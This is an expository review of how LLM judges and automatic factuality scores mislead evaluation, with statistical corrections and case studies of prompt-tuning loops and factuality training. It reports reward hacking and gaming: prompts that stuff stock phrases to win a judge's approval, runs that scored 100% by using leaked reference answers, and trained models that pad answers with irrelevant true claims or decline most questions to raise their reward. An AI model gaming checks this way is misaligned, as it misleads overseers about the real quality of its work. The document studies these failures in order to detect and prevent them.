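A judge's assessment can also depend on how a claim is written. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, lists three documented effects. Judges can favour an answer because of its position in a list, because of its length, or because the same model wrote it, which is called self-preference. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for making web content more prominent in AI-generated answers, warns that the risk is greatest when one model writes the text, produces the response and grades it.

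Because of these effects, a judge may have different error rates on different writers' texts. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa with human labels was 0.76 on items from professionals' reports but 0.47 on items from language models' reports. Gemini's fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73. Kappa depends on the share of true items, so a difference in that share could explain part of these drops, but Gemini's raw agreement also fell, from 94% to 88%.

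*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a more serious example, in which LLM judges compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam-style questions with known answers. In biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The other judge's scores also wrongly ranked Gemma below Qwen. Self-preference alone can't explain this, because Mistral Large wasn't grading its own answers.

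A company that measured the judge's errors on text by employees needs to measure them again on the AI's text when it uses AI to rewrite old pages. A cheap extra test is to have someone rewrite a few hundred claims without changing their meaning, making some longer and others more confident in tone. If the judge then accepts a different share of the claims, the difference is due to style.

### Correcting the score with the judge's error rates

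A company doesn't have to accept the judge's raw score. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, the judge gives the example repository

judged accuracy = 0.828 × 0.95 + 0.172 × 0.40 = 85.5%.

The true figure is 82.8%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which runs this equation backwards, removes the bias:

accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / J

= (0.8554 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 82.8%.

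The calculation is exact here because the error rates are known, but in practice the company has to estimate them. A random calibration set of 400 claims would contain about 331 true claims and 69 false ones. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for sensitivity and about 12 for specificity. If the sample showed a specificity of 70% instead of 60%, the formula would give 85.4%, and if it showed 50%, the formula would give 79.0%.

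Lee and colleagues derived the margin for the corrected estimate. When the judge has graded the whole collection, only the uncertainty in its error rates remains:

margin of error = 1.96 × √((1 − a)² × q₀ × (1 − q₀) / m₀ + a² × q₁ × (1 − q₁) / m₁) / J,

where a is accuracy, q₁ is sensitivity, q₀ is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true and false claims in the sample. For the example, this gives ±5.1 points. The 400 expert checks alone would give ±3.7 points, so adding the judge has made the estimate less precise. The reason is the division by J. At 0.55, it multiplies every error in the numerator by about 1.8, and the weaker the judge, the worse this becomes.

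If sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would have to be about 90% before this correction beat the experts alone in the example repository. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None was good enough to make the correction more precise than human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than the weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. A company would have to find out whether its own documents are more like Chatbot Arena or AlpacaEval.

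### Using the judge to improve the expert estimate

The difference estimator makes better use of the same 400 checks. It starts with the judge's score for the whole collection and adds the average gap between the experts' verdicts and the judge's verdicts in the sample:

accuracy = judged accuracy of the collection + (share the experts find true − share the judge accepts in the sample).

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining many machine predictions with a few reliable labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues published the method in *Science* in 2023.

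Suppose the random sample happens to contain a higher share of true claims than the whole collection. The experts find 340 of the 400 sampled claims true (85.0%), and the judge accepts 347 (86.8%). The judge accepts only 85.5% of claims in the whole collection, which suggests that the sample is slightly too favourable. The difference estimator gives 85.5% + 85.0% − 86.8%, or about 83.8% when calculated from unrounded figures. This is closer to the true 82.8% than the experts' 85.0%.

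Its precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. For each claim, the gap is 0 if they agree, +1 if the judge rejects a true claim and −1 if it accepts a false one. In the example, they disagree on 11.0% of claims and the average gap is −0.027, so the variance of the gap is 0.110 − 0.027², or 0.109. The variance of the experts' verdicts alone is 0.142. With 400 checks, the margin is therefore

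1.96 × √(0.109 / 400) = ±3.2 points.

An audit without the judge would need about 520 checks for that margin. If each check takes 15 minutes, the judge saves about 30 hours of expert time.

| Method, 400 expert checks | Expected estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge's raw score | 85.5% | 2.7 points too high |
| Experts alone | 82.8% | ±3.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 82.8% | ±5.1 points |
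| Difference estimator | 82.8% | ±3.2 points |
| Difference estimator with a tuned weight | 82.8% | ±3.0 points |

The last row is a refinement called PPI++, in which the auditor gives the judge a weight, λ:

accuracy = share the experts find true + λ × (judged accuracy of the collection − share the judge accepts in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for the example is about 0.63, which gives about the same margin as using the judge's verdicts to form strata.

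The weight given to the judge matters most where errors are rare. Suppose 2% of policy claims are wrong and experts check 300 claims. The expert checks alone give a margin of about ±1.6 points. The plain difference estimator widens it to ±2.7, because the judge disagrees with the experts on 5.7% of claims, far more than the 2% that are wrong. The best weight, about 0.19, gives a margin of ±1.5. When a collection is already very accurate, the judge therefore adds almost nothing to the expert estimate, even if it is good at finding claims for people to review.

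*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The reduction in its experiments was smaller still. The policies are a comparable case, since the judge grades 94.3% of them correctly, which is below the policies' own accuracy of 98%.

*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently tested the basic method, prediction-powered inference, against an earlier approach to analysing machine predictions. In simulations, the intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true value as often as they should, while those from the earlier approach did so only under very strong assumptions.

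### The sample must be random and the error rates must not have changed

Both corrections depend on the expert sample being random. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* advises people to focus on the items a judge flags as borderline or inconsistent. This is a sensible way to find mistakes but a bad way to estimate accuracy. In the example repository, the judge rejects 14,460 claims, of which about 29% are true. If the experts checked only those, they would miss the 6,880 false claims the judge accepted and couldn't estimate the judge's specificity. A company that wants to do both should keep a random sample for the estimate and send the doubtful claims to a separate queue.

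The experts should also grade each claim before they see the judge's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a post from the University of New Hampshire, warns that people who correct a judge's output may end up rubber-stamping it. If the experts went along with the judge on half of the false claims it accepted, agreement in the example would rise from 89.0% to 92.4%, and the experts' estimate of accuracy would rise from 82.8% to 86.2%. The company would then overestimate how accurate both its judge and its documents are.

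The other assumption is that the judge's error rates have not changed since the experts measured them. This holds if the experts draw a new random sample each time and the same version of the judge grades both the sample and the collection. It may not hold when a company reuses old labels to save money, and then the two corrections fail in different ways.

Suppose the repository's accuracy rises to 90% next year while the judge's error rates stay the same. Judged accuracy becomes 89.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula with last year's error rates correctly gives 90%. The difference estimator subtracts last year's gap of 2.7 points and gives 86.8%, which is too low because the judge now rejects more true claims and accepts fewer false ones. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, despite its wider margin of error.

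Suppose accuracy stays at 82.8% but specificity falls from 60% to 40%, perhaps because an agent has learned to write claims that the judge accepts. Judged accuracy rises to 89.0%. With the old labels, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 89.1% and the difference estimator gives 86.2%. Both wrongly show an improvement, and only new expert checks can reveal the drop in specificity.

In Fiedler's biology example, Mistral Large's error rates were measured once and applied to both models. This correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, when Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. That was far worse than the uncorrected gap of 12.7 points. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. J was 0.09, too low for any of the methods to work well.

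*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. A company could measure these rates separately for policies and project notes. But each group then needs its own sample with enough false claims, and the sample for policies would have to be large because only one claim in 50 is false.

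### What to report

Recent guidance also calls for more than a raw score. Fiedler asks researchers to state whether a score is corrected, by which method, and with how many human labels. He also asks them to give a confidence interval, explain which sources of uncertainty it covers, and report sensitivity, specificity and J, each with its own interval. If J is low, he advises them to weaken the claim rather than pick the method with the most favourable result.

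*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which audits LLM judges used to assess occupations, includes a reporting standard. It says researchers should decide whether they want to measure single items, groups or a whole population before they choose a judge. They should also report signed bias, meaning how far the judge scores too high or too low. In the example repository, the judge ranks the three groups correctly but scores policies 4.1 points too low and project notes 8.5 points too high. Applying the whole-repository correction of −2.7 points would make the policy score less accurate by lowering it further.

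The standard also calls for one dataset to tune the judge and another to confirm its performance. If a company tries 20 prompts on the same 400 claims and keeps the best, part of that prompt's success will be luck. Testing it on a new random sample would show how well it works. *Dear Algo* treats the model version, prompt, grading rules, scale, settings and threshold as one instrument, which needs new validation when any of them changes. A supplier's model update can make last month's error rates out of date even if the company changes nothing.

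*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends using different model families to write and to judge, hiding from the judge which version of a text is new, and keeping at least one measure that doesn't depend on a judge. For internal documents, that measure could be the number of customer refunds caused by a wrong page, though such counts respond slowly and miss errors that nobody has reported.

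A useful report on the example repository could be short. It would give the difference estimator's accuracy figure of 82.8%, with a margin of 3.2 points, and state that experts checked a random sample of 400 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. It would also include the raw score of 85.5%, the judge's sensitivity of 95% (±2 points) and specificity of 60% (±12 points), the exact model and prompt, and the dates of the checks and of the records the experts used. From the specificity, a manager could see that the judge misses about four in ten false claims, which the 89% agreement rate alone would not show.

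## Contract review prompts tuned against a model's grades

An LLM judge's mistakes matter more when software uses its grades to decide what to change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running software that repeatedly rewrote a language model's prompt (its instructions) and kept the versions that scored higher. Most of the work was reviewing commercial contracts and compliance documents. Some of the higher-scoring prompts were no better than the ones they replaced, and a few were worse.

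### How the loop works

In its simplest form, the loop uses three language models. One reviews contract clauses for breaches of the company's rules, another grades the reviews, and the third uses the failures to rewrite the reviewer's prompt. The software then runs the reviewer again and keeps the new prompt if the score improves. The loop changes only the prompt and doesn't retrain any model, so people can read the prompt and restore an earlier version.

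For the compliance tests, human contract reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke a rule, marked the offending passage, and written down their reason. The model's verdict had to match theirs, and an LLM judge decided whether its reason meant the same. For the passage, the software calculated

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage,

and required at least 50%. This rule fails some good answers. If the human reviewer marked 60 words and the model quoted only the 25 that mattered, the overlap is 42%. In two other sets of contract tests, the judge alone decided whether a free-form review met the written requirements for each case.

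All of this evidence comes from one author, Wahi, who used ten test sets of 9 to 100 cases, most with fewer than 20. Wahi ran each test once, although repeating a test usually changed the result by at most one case. All the models belonged to a single family, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the systems are private. Wahi adds in a follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), that the observations did not come from a controlled comparison. They are good evidence that such failures happen in commercial use, but they don't show how often.

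### Stock phrases that raised the reasoning score

In one case, the judge grading the reviewer's reasons gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The rewriting model changed the prompt so that the reviewer opened every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the reasons, up from 23.1%, but the reviewer identified defects no more precisely than before.

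The original 23.1% may have been too low. In another example, the model and a human agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The model explained that the target was not something the contractor could control and deliver, while the human said it belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. Some of the rise to 80.0% may therefore have come from sound explanations that passed only after the change. Experts would have had to grade explanations from before and after the change to show how much.

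The score could rise this far without any improvement in the explanations, as some invented figures show. Suppose half of the explanations are entirely sound, and the judge accepts 40% of the sound ones and 6% of the unsound ones. The score is then 23%. If the stock phrases raise those rates to 90% and 70%, the score rises to 80%, while the judge's specificity falls from 94% to 30%. A company that had measured the judge's original error rates could have noticed that they had changed, because with a sensitivity of 40%, even perfect explanations would score only about 40%.

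Wahi doesn't say how many explanations the judge graded. The compliance test sets have 9 to 19 cases each. In a set of that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% is impossible with 13 cases. Unless the figures combine several sets, the judge graded a small number of explanations both before and after the change, and the two numbers were different.

Legal reasoning seems hard for LLM judges in general. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested them on passages meant to explain the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Most judges reached only fair agreement with a legal expert (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4), and they often gave inconsistent verdicts on the same document. The test used only 30 documents, so these figures are uncertain.

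A company can limit the damage by giving the judge less influence over the total score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes contract review, weights the judged reasons at 30%. The rest comes from fixed checks, such as whether the reported violations match a reference list. But a rise from 23.1% to 80.0% in the judged part would still add 17 points to the total. It would be safer to accept a new prompt only if the reviewer also finds at least as many real violations as before and raises no more false alarms.

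### A wrong label that removed correct rules

The reference labels can also be wrong. Wahi's company used software to turn human reviewers' comments into labels. The software recorded a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the record, even if the comment described a violation. It labelled one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses as compliant.

The reviewing model correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the incorrect label and counted this as a false alarm. The loop then treated the correct answer as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This raised the score but made the model worse at reviewing contracts. Wahi doesn't report how many labels were wrong or how anyone noticed that the rules were gone.

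A single wrong label does the most damage when few other cases test the same rule. If only one of 17 cases concerns tax and its label is wrong, deleting the tax rules can raise the score from 16 to 17. If the set had two more tax cases with correct labels, the deletion would gain one case and lose two, so the loop would reject it. But extra cases help only if their labels are right, and this fault could turn any number of violations into compliant clauses.

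Testing the new prompt on fresh cases would not reliably expose the mistake, because the same software might have mislabelled those too. A person should check the original evidence before the loop deletes a rule. In this example, reading the human reviewer's comment would probably have revealed the mistake.

A judge can mislead the loop in the same way even when the label is right. One clause contained a stray semicolon and a 36-month initial term with automatic renewal, which broke the company's limits. The reviewing model reported the term and renewal as the main violation, and the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon. A loop that tried to correct this "failure" could teach the model to prioritize punctuation errors over terms that break the company's limits.

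### A broken prompt that won

Wahi ran a second loop to tune the prompt of a judge rather than a reviewer. This judge graded software code, not contracts, from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The goal was to reduce the average distance between the judge's grades and the reference grades.

In an early version, the rewriting model replaced all of the judge's grading criteria with a line of placeholder text. Without criteria, the judge returned prose with no grades. The scoring software couldn't read it, so it filled in a 3 for every quality without raising a warning. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop chose the broken prompt. The mistake went unnoticed until a person audited the result.

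Filling in a 3 worked because the reference grades were close to the middle of the scale and the judge's grades were too high. If experts give four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, a lenient judge that gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1.25. Giving every program a 3 has an average error of 0.5, although it doesn't show which program is best.

The original judge was already less accurate than a constant grade of 3. A company can calculate the error of the best constant grade in minutes and reject any judge that does no better. It should also count a missing grade as a failure instead of replacing it with an average grade.

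Scoring software can also reject a good prompt. One rewrite asked the contract reviewer for a list of findings instead of the usual format. The answers were correct, but the scoring program crashed on the list. Depending on the setup, such a crash either stopped the whole run or gave the new prompt a score of 0%, so the loop discarded it. The software now checks that each rewrite keeps the required output format before testing it.

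### From 80% agreement on 15 items to 51.9% on all 54

The code judge's grades exactly matched the reference grades for 12 of the 15 codebases used to tune it (80%). With the same prompt, the judge matched on 28 of all 54 codebases (51.9%). If the 54 include the original 15 and those results didn't change, the judge matched on 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, in which the prompt had become fitted to the 15 codebases rather than to grading code in general. This is probably part of the explanation, but 15 cases would give an imprecise result even without tuning, since the 95% Wilson interval for 12 out of 15 is about 55% to 93%.

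But the reference grades also came from different sources. Senior engineers graded 15 codebases, apparently the same 15. The company then tuned a strong model until its grades were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to grade the other 39. Some of the drop may reflect differences between the model's grades and those the engineers would have given. The labelling model, too, might have overfitted to the grades it was tuned on. Engineers could test this by grading a random sample of the 39 without seeing the model's grades.

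### Giving reasons before the grade

The code judge was often too lenient. It praised one program's error handling as defensive and gave the program 4 out of 5, although the program contained passwords and discarded every error message. Four rounds of the loop went to changing the criteria and adding verification steps to correct such mistakes. In the sixth round, the criteria stayed the same, but the judge had to write its reasons before giving a grade.

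| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Original criteria | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum grade for server code with memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum grade for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
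| 6 | Reasons before the grade | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The improvement likely occurs because a language model writes its answer in order, so reasons that come first can influence the grade. An explanation written after the grade can only justify it.

The rise in agreement from 42.6% to 51.9% amounts to five more codebases, and the gain over the original prompt is only three. Round 5 had the lowest agreement of all six rounds, so some improvement in the next round was likely by chance. Even if five codebases changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16. The fall in average error from 0.72 to 0.57 is more encouraging, but most of the reference grades still came from a model.

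Outside evidence partly supports asking for reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges told to give a verdict without an explanation were generally less reliable on an easier set of cases. On a harder set, weaker models often became much worse, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly. The experiment removed the reasons instead of moving them after the verdict, so it doesn't directly test Wahi's change. But the change costs almost nothing, and a company can easily test it on its own documents.

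### Checking each rewrite

Wahi's later system has another language model review each rewrite before the loop uses it, checking, for example, whether a new rule will apply beyond the test cases. A limit on the length of contracts is legitimate if it comes from the company's policy, but it may be wrong for the next contract if the rewriting model inferred it from three failed cases. The wording can be identical in both cases, so the reviewing model has to judge where the rule came from.

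Fixed rules in the software can override this model's approval. They limit how many instructions and examples a rewrite may add, and require the rewrite to keep the output format. A rewrite that passes these checks must also pass a new run of the tests. This run is essential because six rewrites that passed the fixed checks and that the model approved then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

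Wahi counted 13 changes that the automatic checks rejected or reversed in about 50 rounds of rewriting. This count does not reliably measure how many failures the checks prevented. It includes the placeholder prompt, although the paper says elsewhere that the loop selected it and only a person caught it. It also includes two rewrites with more examples than the checks allowed, although the rewriting model's instructions permitted that many.

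Testing uses most of the computation. In one run on 100 contract cases, the tests used about 45 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the models that diagnosed failures, rewrote the prompt and reviewed the changes used about 15,000. Reusing a small set of cases saves computation but makes the score less trustworthy.

### Cases held back from tuning

To test whether a new prompt works on unfamiliar contracts, Wahi sets some cases aside before tuning begins. The rewriting model never sees these cases or the details of how the reviewer failed on them. The software records only the overall score, which a person can compare with the score on the cases used for tuning.

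In the largest test set, the software used 81 contracts for tuning and held back 19. The score rose by 11.1 points on the tuning contracts and 10.5 on the held-back ones. Wahi considers only this result strong enough to support a claim that the improvement carries over to new contracts. But on 19 contracts, 10.5 points is a net gain of two. The software held back only four to eight cases in smaller sets, and none in sets of fewer than 20.

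Larger experiments show how misleading a small tuning set can be. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, used tasks with known answers, such as classifying questions and solving maths problems, so they didn't need an LLM judge whose biases could inflate the scores. When the loop chose prompts using 16 cases, its final score was still 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-back cases. With 256 cases, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

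The reason is that the highest score is likely to be partly luck. Suppose four rewrites are exactly as good as the current prompt, but each changes the result in 10% of cases, half for the better and half for the worse. With 16 cases, the measured gain from one rewrite has a standard deviation of √(0.10 / 16), or 7.9 points. If the errors in the four measured gains are independent, the largest gain will average 1.03 standard deviations above zero, so the best rewrite will appear to improve the score by about 8 points. With 256 cases, the apparent gain is about 2 points. Reusing the same cases for many rounds can increase the error.

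A prompt that already works well leaves less room for real gains. When Hu and Tang started from such a prompt and used 16 cases, the loop's reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On cases held back from tuning, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. Tuning did even more harm in *MAGE* (2026), where prompts tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on a small test, compared with 62.4% for the original.

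Tuning against LLM judges can still produce real improvement. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tuned a system that writes research reports with citations. Its score depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the cited pages supported the claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best prompt gained 0.202 on the 24 cases used to choose it, but only 0.079 on 500 cases about new topics, which was still well outside the range expected from chance. The improvement also appeared in a small check on 12 tasks judged by a model from another company.

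Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised answers to training questions. These seem not to have helped, because the prompt gained only 0.090 on those same questions, about the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues think the 0.202 was inflated because the loop chose the best result from a small set graded by an inconsistent judge. They also found that performance on new topics rose by an average of 0.075 when the rewriting model received feedback on which aspects of the citations were weak, but fell by an average of 0.021 when it received only a total score. Each average covers only two runs, but the difference suggests that hiding the judge's reasons from the rewriting model may prevent real improvement as well as imitation.

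Testing on held-back cases shows whether a prompt has overfitted to particular contracts, but not whether it exploits the judge. If the same judge grades reviews of the new contracts, stock phrases will raise the grades there too. Wahi's follow-up paper therefore distinguishes testing on new cases from using an independent evaluator. A company needs both. It could, for example, have experts grade the original and final prompts' reviews of contracts that the tuning loop has never used. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and latest prompts on 64 untouched cases removed the bias on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Detecting a difference of two or three points would take a few hundred cases.

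### A case that no honest review can pass

One set of 47 contract cases included a mistaken reference answer, which required the reviewer to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. No sensible review would do this, so the highest honest score was 46 out of 47. Some runs had access to the reference answers and scored 100%, while the same system without access scored 68.1%. The mistake made this access detectable, because a perfect score required matching the faulty answer.

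Wahi now adds such cases deliberately. If the reviewer passes one, the software starts an investigation before anyone trusts the result. In the follow-up paper, Wahi cautions that a pass is a warning, not proof, since it could also come from coincidence, an ambiguous case or a fault in the scoring software. A system with access to the answers could still fail the impossible case and pass the rest.

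A company should leave impossible cases out of the reported score. Without the full stop, the clean result is 32 out of 46, or 69.6%. The company also shouldn't treat a reviewer's failure on an impossible case as evidence that the rest of its score is sound. An honest reviewer should fail that case, but the reviewer that used stock phrases and the one that lost its tax rules could also have failed it while their scores on the other cases rose.

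## Language models trained to score well on factuality checks

Wahi's loop changed only a prompt, but an automatic factuality score can also guide the training of a language model. Training changes the numbers inside the model, so there is no edited text to inspect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same questions to test models trained with five such methods. None of the methods substantially improved on the same model without factuality training. Some scores rose because a model gave one-word answers or declined more questions, and one reward rises when an answer includes true but irrelevant statements.

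The models answered general questions, such as requests for a biography, rather than writing company documents. But a company would be using the same kind of score if it rewarded an AI writer for the share of its claims that a checker accepts.

### How a factuality check becomes a reward

Amatya and colleagues scored long answers with VeriScore, an automatic check that Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024). A language model first splits the answer into claims. A search engine then retrieves evidence for each claim, and a language model classifies the claim as supported by that evidence or not. The share supported is S / T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims in the answer.

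Earlier checks covered every statement, including ones that nobody could prove true or false. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines as descriptions of a single event or state that can be checked against reliable outside sources. The score still measures support rather than accuracy, because if the search finds nothing for a true claim, that claim counts the same as a false one.

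Researchers use factuality scores in two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then writes new answers to be scored, so the scores reflect its latest behaviour. In preference training, software scores a batch of answers in advance and marks the better of two answers to the same question. Training then makes the better answer more likely than the worse one.

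Two of the five methods use preference training. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pairs the model's own answers by their share of correct claims. *FactAlign* (2024) uses labels that mark whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, rather than pairs. The other three methods use reinforcement learning. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) and *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly reward correct answers to short questions, while *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) rewards the supported claims in long answers. Amatya and colleagues call this last method FactGRPO.

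Training on more accurate text can make a model less accurate. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues had a small model write biographies, and 39.1% of its facts were correct. With a search tool, 55.4% were correct. They then trained the model to prefer the search-assisted biographies to its own, and the share of correct facts it produced without the tool fell to 23.5%. When they instead trained it to prefer its own better biographies to its worse ones, the share was 41.6%. They attribute the drop to training on search-assisted text that contained facts the model didn't know, which encouraged it to make claims beyond its knowledge.

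### True claims that don't answer the question

The main term in Chen and colleagues' reward is

S / (1 + T).

An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8 / 11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the score rises to 18 / 21, or 0.86, although the answer is no better. The percentage of claims that are supported would also rise, from 80% to 90%. Amatya and colleagues call these additions filler claims.

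Under this formula, adding a claim with probability p of passing the check changes the expected score to (S + p) / (2 + T), which is higher than the current score whenever p is greater than the current score. At a score of 0.73, adding a specific claim with a 60% chance of passing lowers the expected reward, while adding a safe generality with a 99% chance raises it. On a company's refund page, the specific claim might be an unusual exception to the policy, and the generality might be a sentence explaining what a refund is.

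Chen and colleagues noticed this problem themselves. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They then trained the same base model with several versions of the reward. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the base model's, and a win rate below 50% means GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers more often.

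| What the reward counts | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No factuality training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with a higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

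The model with the highest share of supported claims had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues examined its answers and found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated its score. They added a bonus of 0.1 for each answer that an LLM judge preferred to the base model's. This raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered the share of supported claims by less than two percentage points.

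The bonus is small compared with what filler can add to the score. In the example above, the ten irrelevant claims add 0.13, so the padded answer would score 0.86 without the bonus, while the original answer would score 0.83 with it. The bonus probably worked because it determined which answer scored higher when their other scores were close, but it doesn't rule out padding.

Amatya and colleagues found similar answers when they trained a model with this method. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the main term. VeriScore also counted bare song titles in a singer's biography as supported claims. In another case, it counted two almost identical sentences calling a woman a community leader as two supported claims, so repetition can raise the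 score.

Whether the training caused the filler is less clear. About 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained filler, the lowest share among the four methods that give long answers. Its biographies averaged 1.1 filler claims each, compared with 1.4 for the base model, measured as the drop in supported claims after a language model removed the irrelevant ones. On general requests, the FactGRPO model averaged 4.4 and the base model 4.0. These figures show that the reward gives credit for filler, but the base model wrote about as much of it without any reward. Chen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that training can exploit the score, because in them the win rate fell as the share of supported claims rose.

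A company could avoid rewarding filler by listing in advance the facts that a page must state. If a refund page needs ten facts and states eight of them correctly, it scores 80%, however many other true sentences it contains. Deleting a required fact lowers the score. The company would still have to count false claims separately and keep the list up to date.

### Higher scores from fewer answers

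A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else encourages guessing, because a wrong guess costs nothing. As *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) explains, training with such a reward maximises the probability of a correct answer. KnowRL instead gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, along with smaller rewards for format and for supported reasoning. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for trying is

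2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

The expected reward for answering exceeds the 1 point for declining only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above two thirds. That threshold may be sensible when wrong answers are harmful, but it lets a model improve its reward on hard questions by declining to answer, without learning anything.

Ren and colleagues tested one of their models on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that is hard for language models. After training, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or five out of 300. The model became safer to use, since a reader who gets no answer can look elsewhere.

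When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for declining to −1, the model gave wrong answers to 78.7% of the questions. A wrong answer also scores −1, so the model never scores higher by declining than by guessing. They describe this guessing as reward hacking. Changing one number in the reward can therefore change whether the model guesses or declines, while its knowledge stays about the same.

Amatya and colleagues tested the trained model that Ren and colleagues had released, using 500 SimpleQA questions and a score that leaves out refusals.

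| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Questions attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Correct answers as a share of attempts | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The score nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell by seven. The score is also very imprecise, since one fewer correct answer would have lowered it to 2.9%. The refusal rate is far higher than the 40.7% in Ren and colleagues' results. It's unclear why, though different test settings may be part of the reason.

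The training settings also had a large effect. In four of Amatya and colleagues' own KnowRL runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of the training questions. Those runs either skipped an initial stage of training on example answers or used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times the paper's. A run that followed the paper on both points kept refusals at about 0.2%.

FAITH had the opposite problem. Dong and colleagues wanted the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the model that Amatya and colleagues trained almost never declined. The published reward may explain this. It adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on an estimate of whether the model knows the answer. This estimate depends on the question, not on the model's response, so declining earns no more than a wrong answer does.

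### One-word answers

The FAITH model's biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the base model. They contained an average of 0.6 claims, including 0.4 supported claims. FAITH still had a higher share of supported claims in its biographies than any other model in the comparison.

On general requests, most of FAITH's answers contained no verifiable claim. Amatya and colleagues scored these answers as zero percent supported, which gave FAITH an average of 10.1%. Leaving them out would raise the average to 78.1%. FAITH could therefore rank last if these answers count as zero, and probably first if they are left out. A company that scores pages faces the same choice, because a page with only a heading has no claims, and so no false ones.

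The short answers came mainly from the example answers that FAITH uses in its first stage, before reinforcement learning. These examples are short replies to quiz questions. After this stage, the model's biographies already averaged three words, and reinforcement learning did not change their length. The reward did not discourage short answers because it accepts an answer that forms only part of the reference answer.

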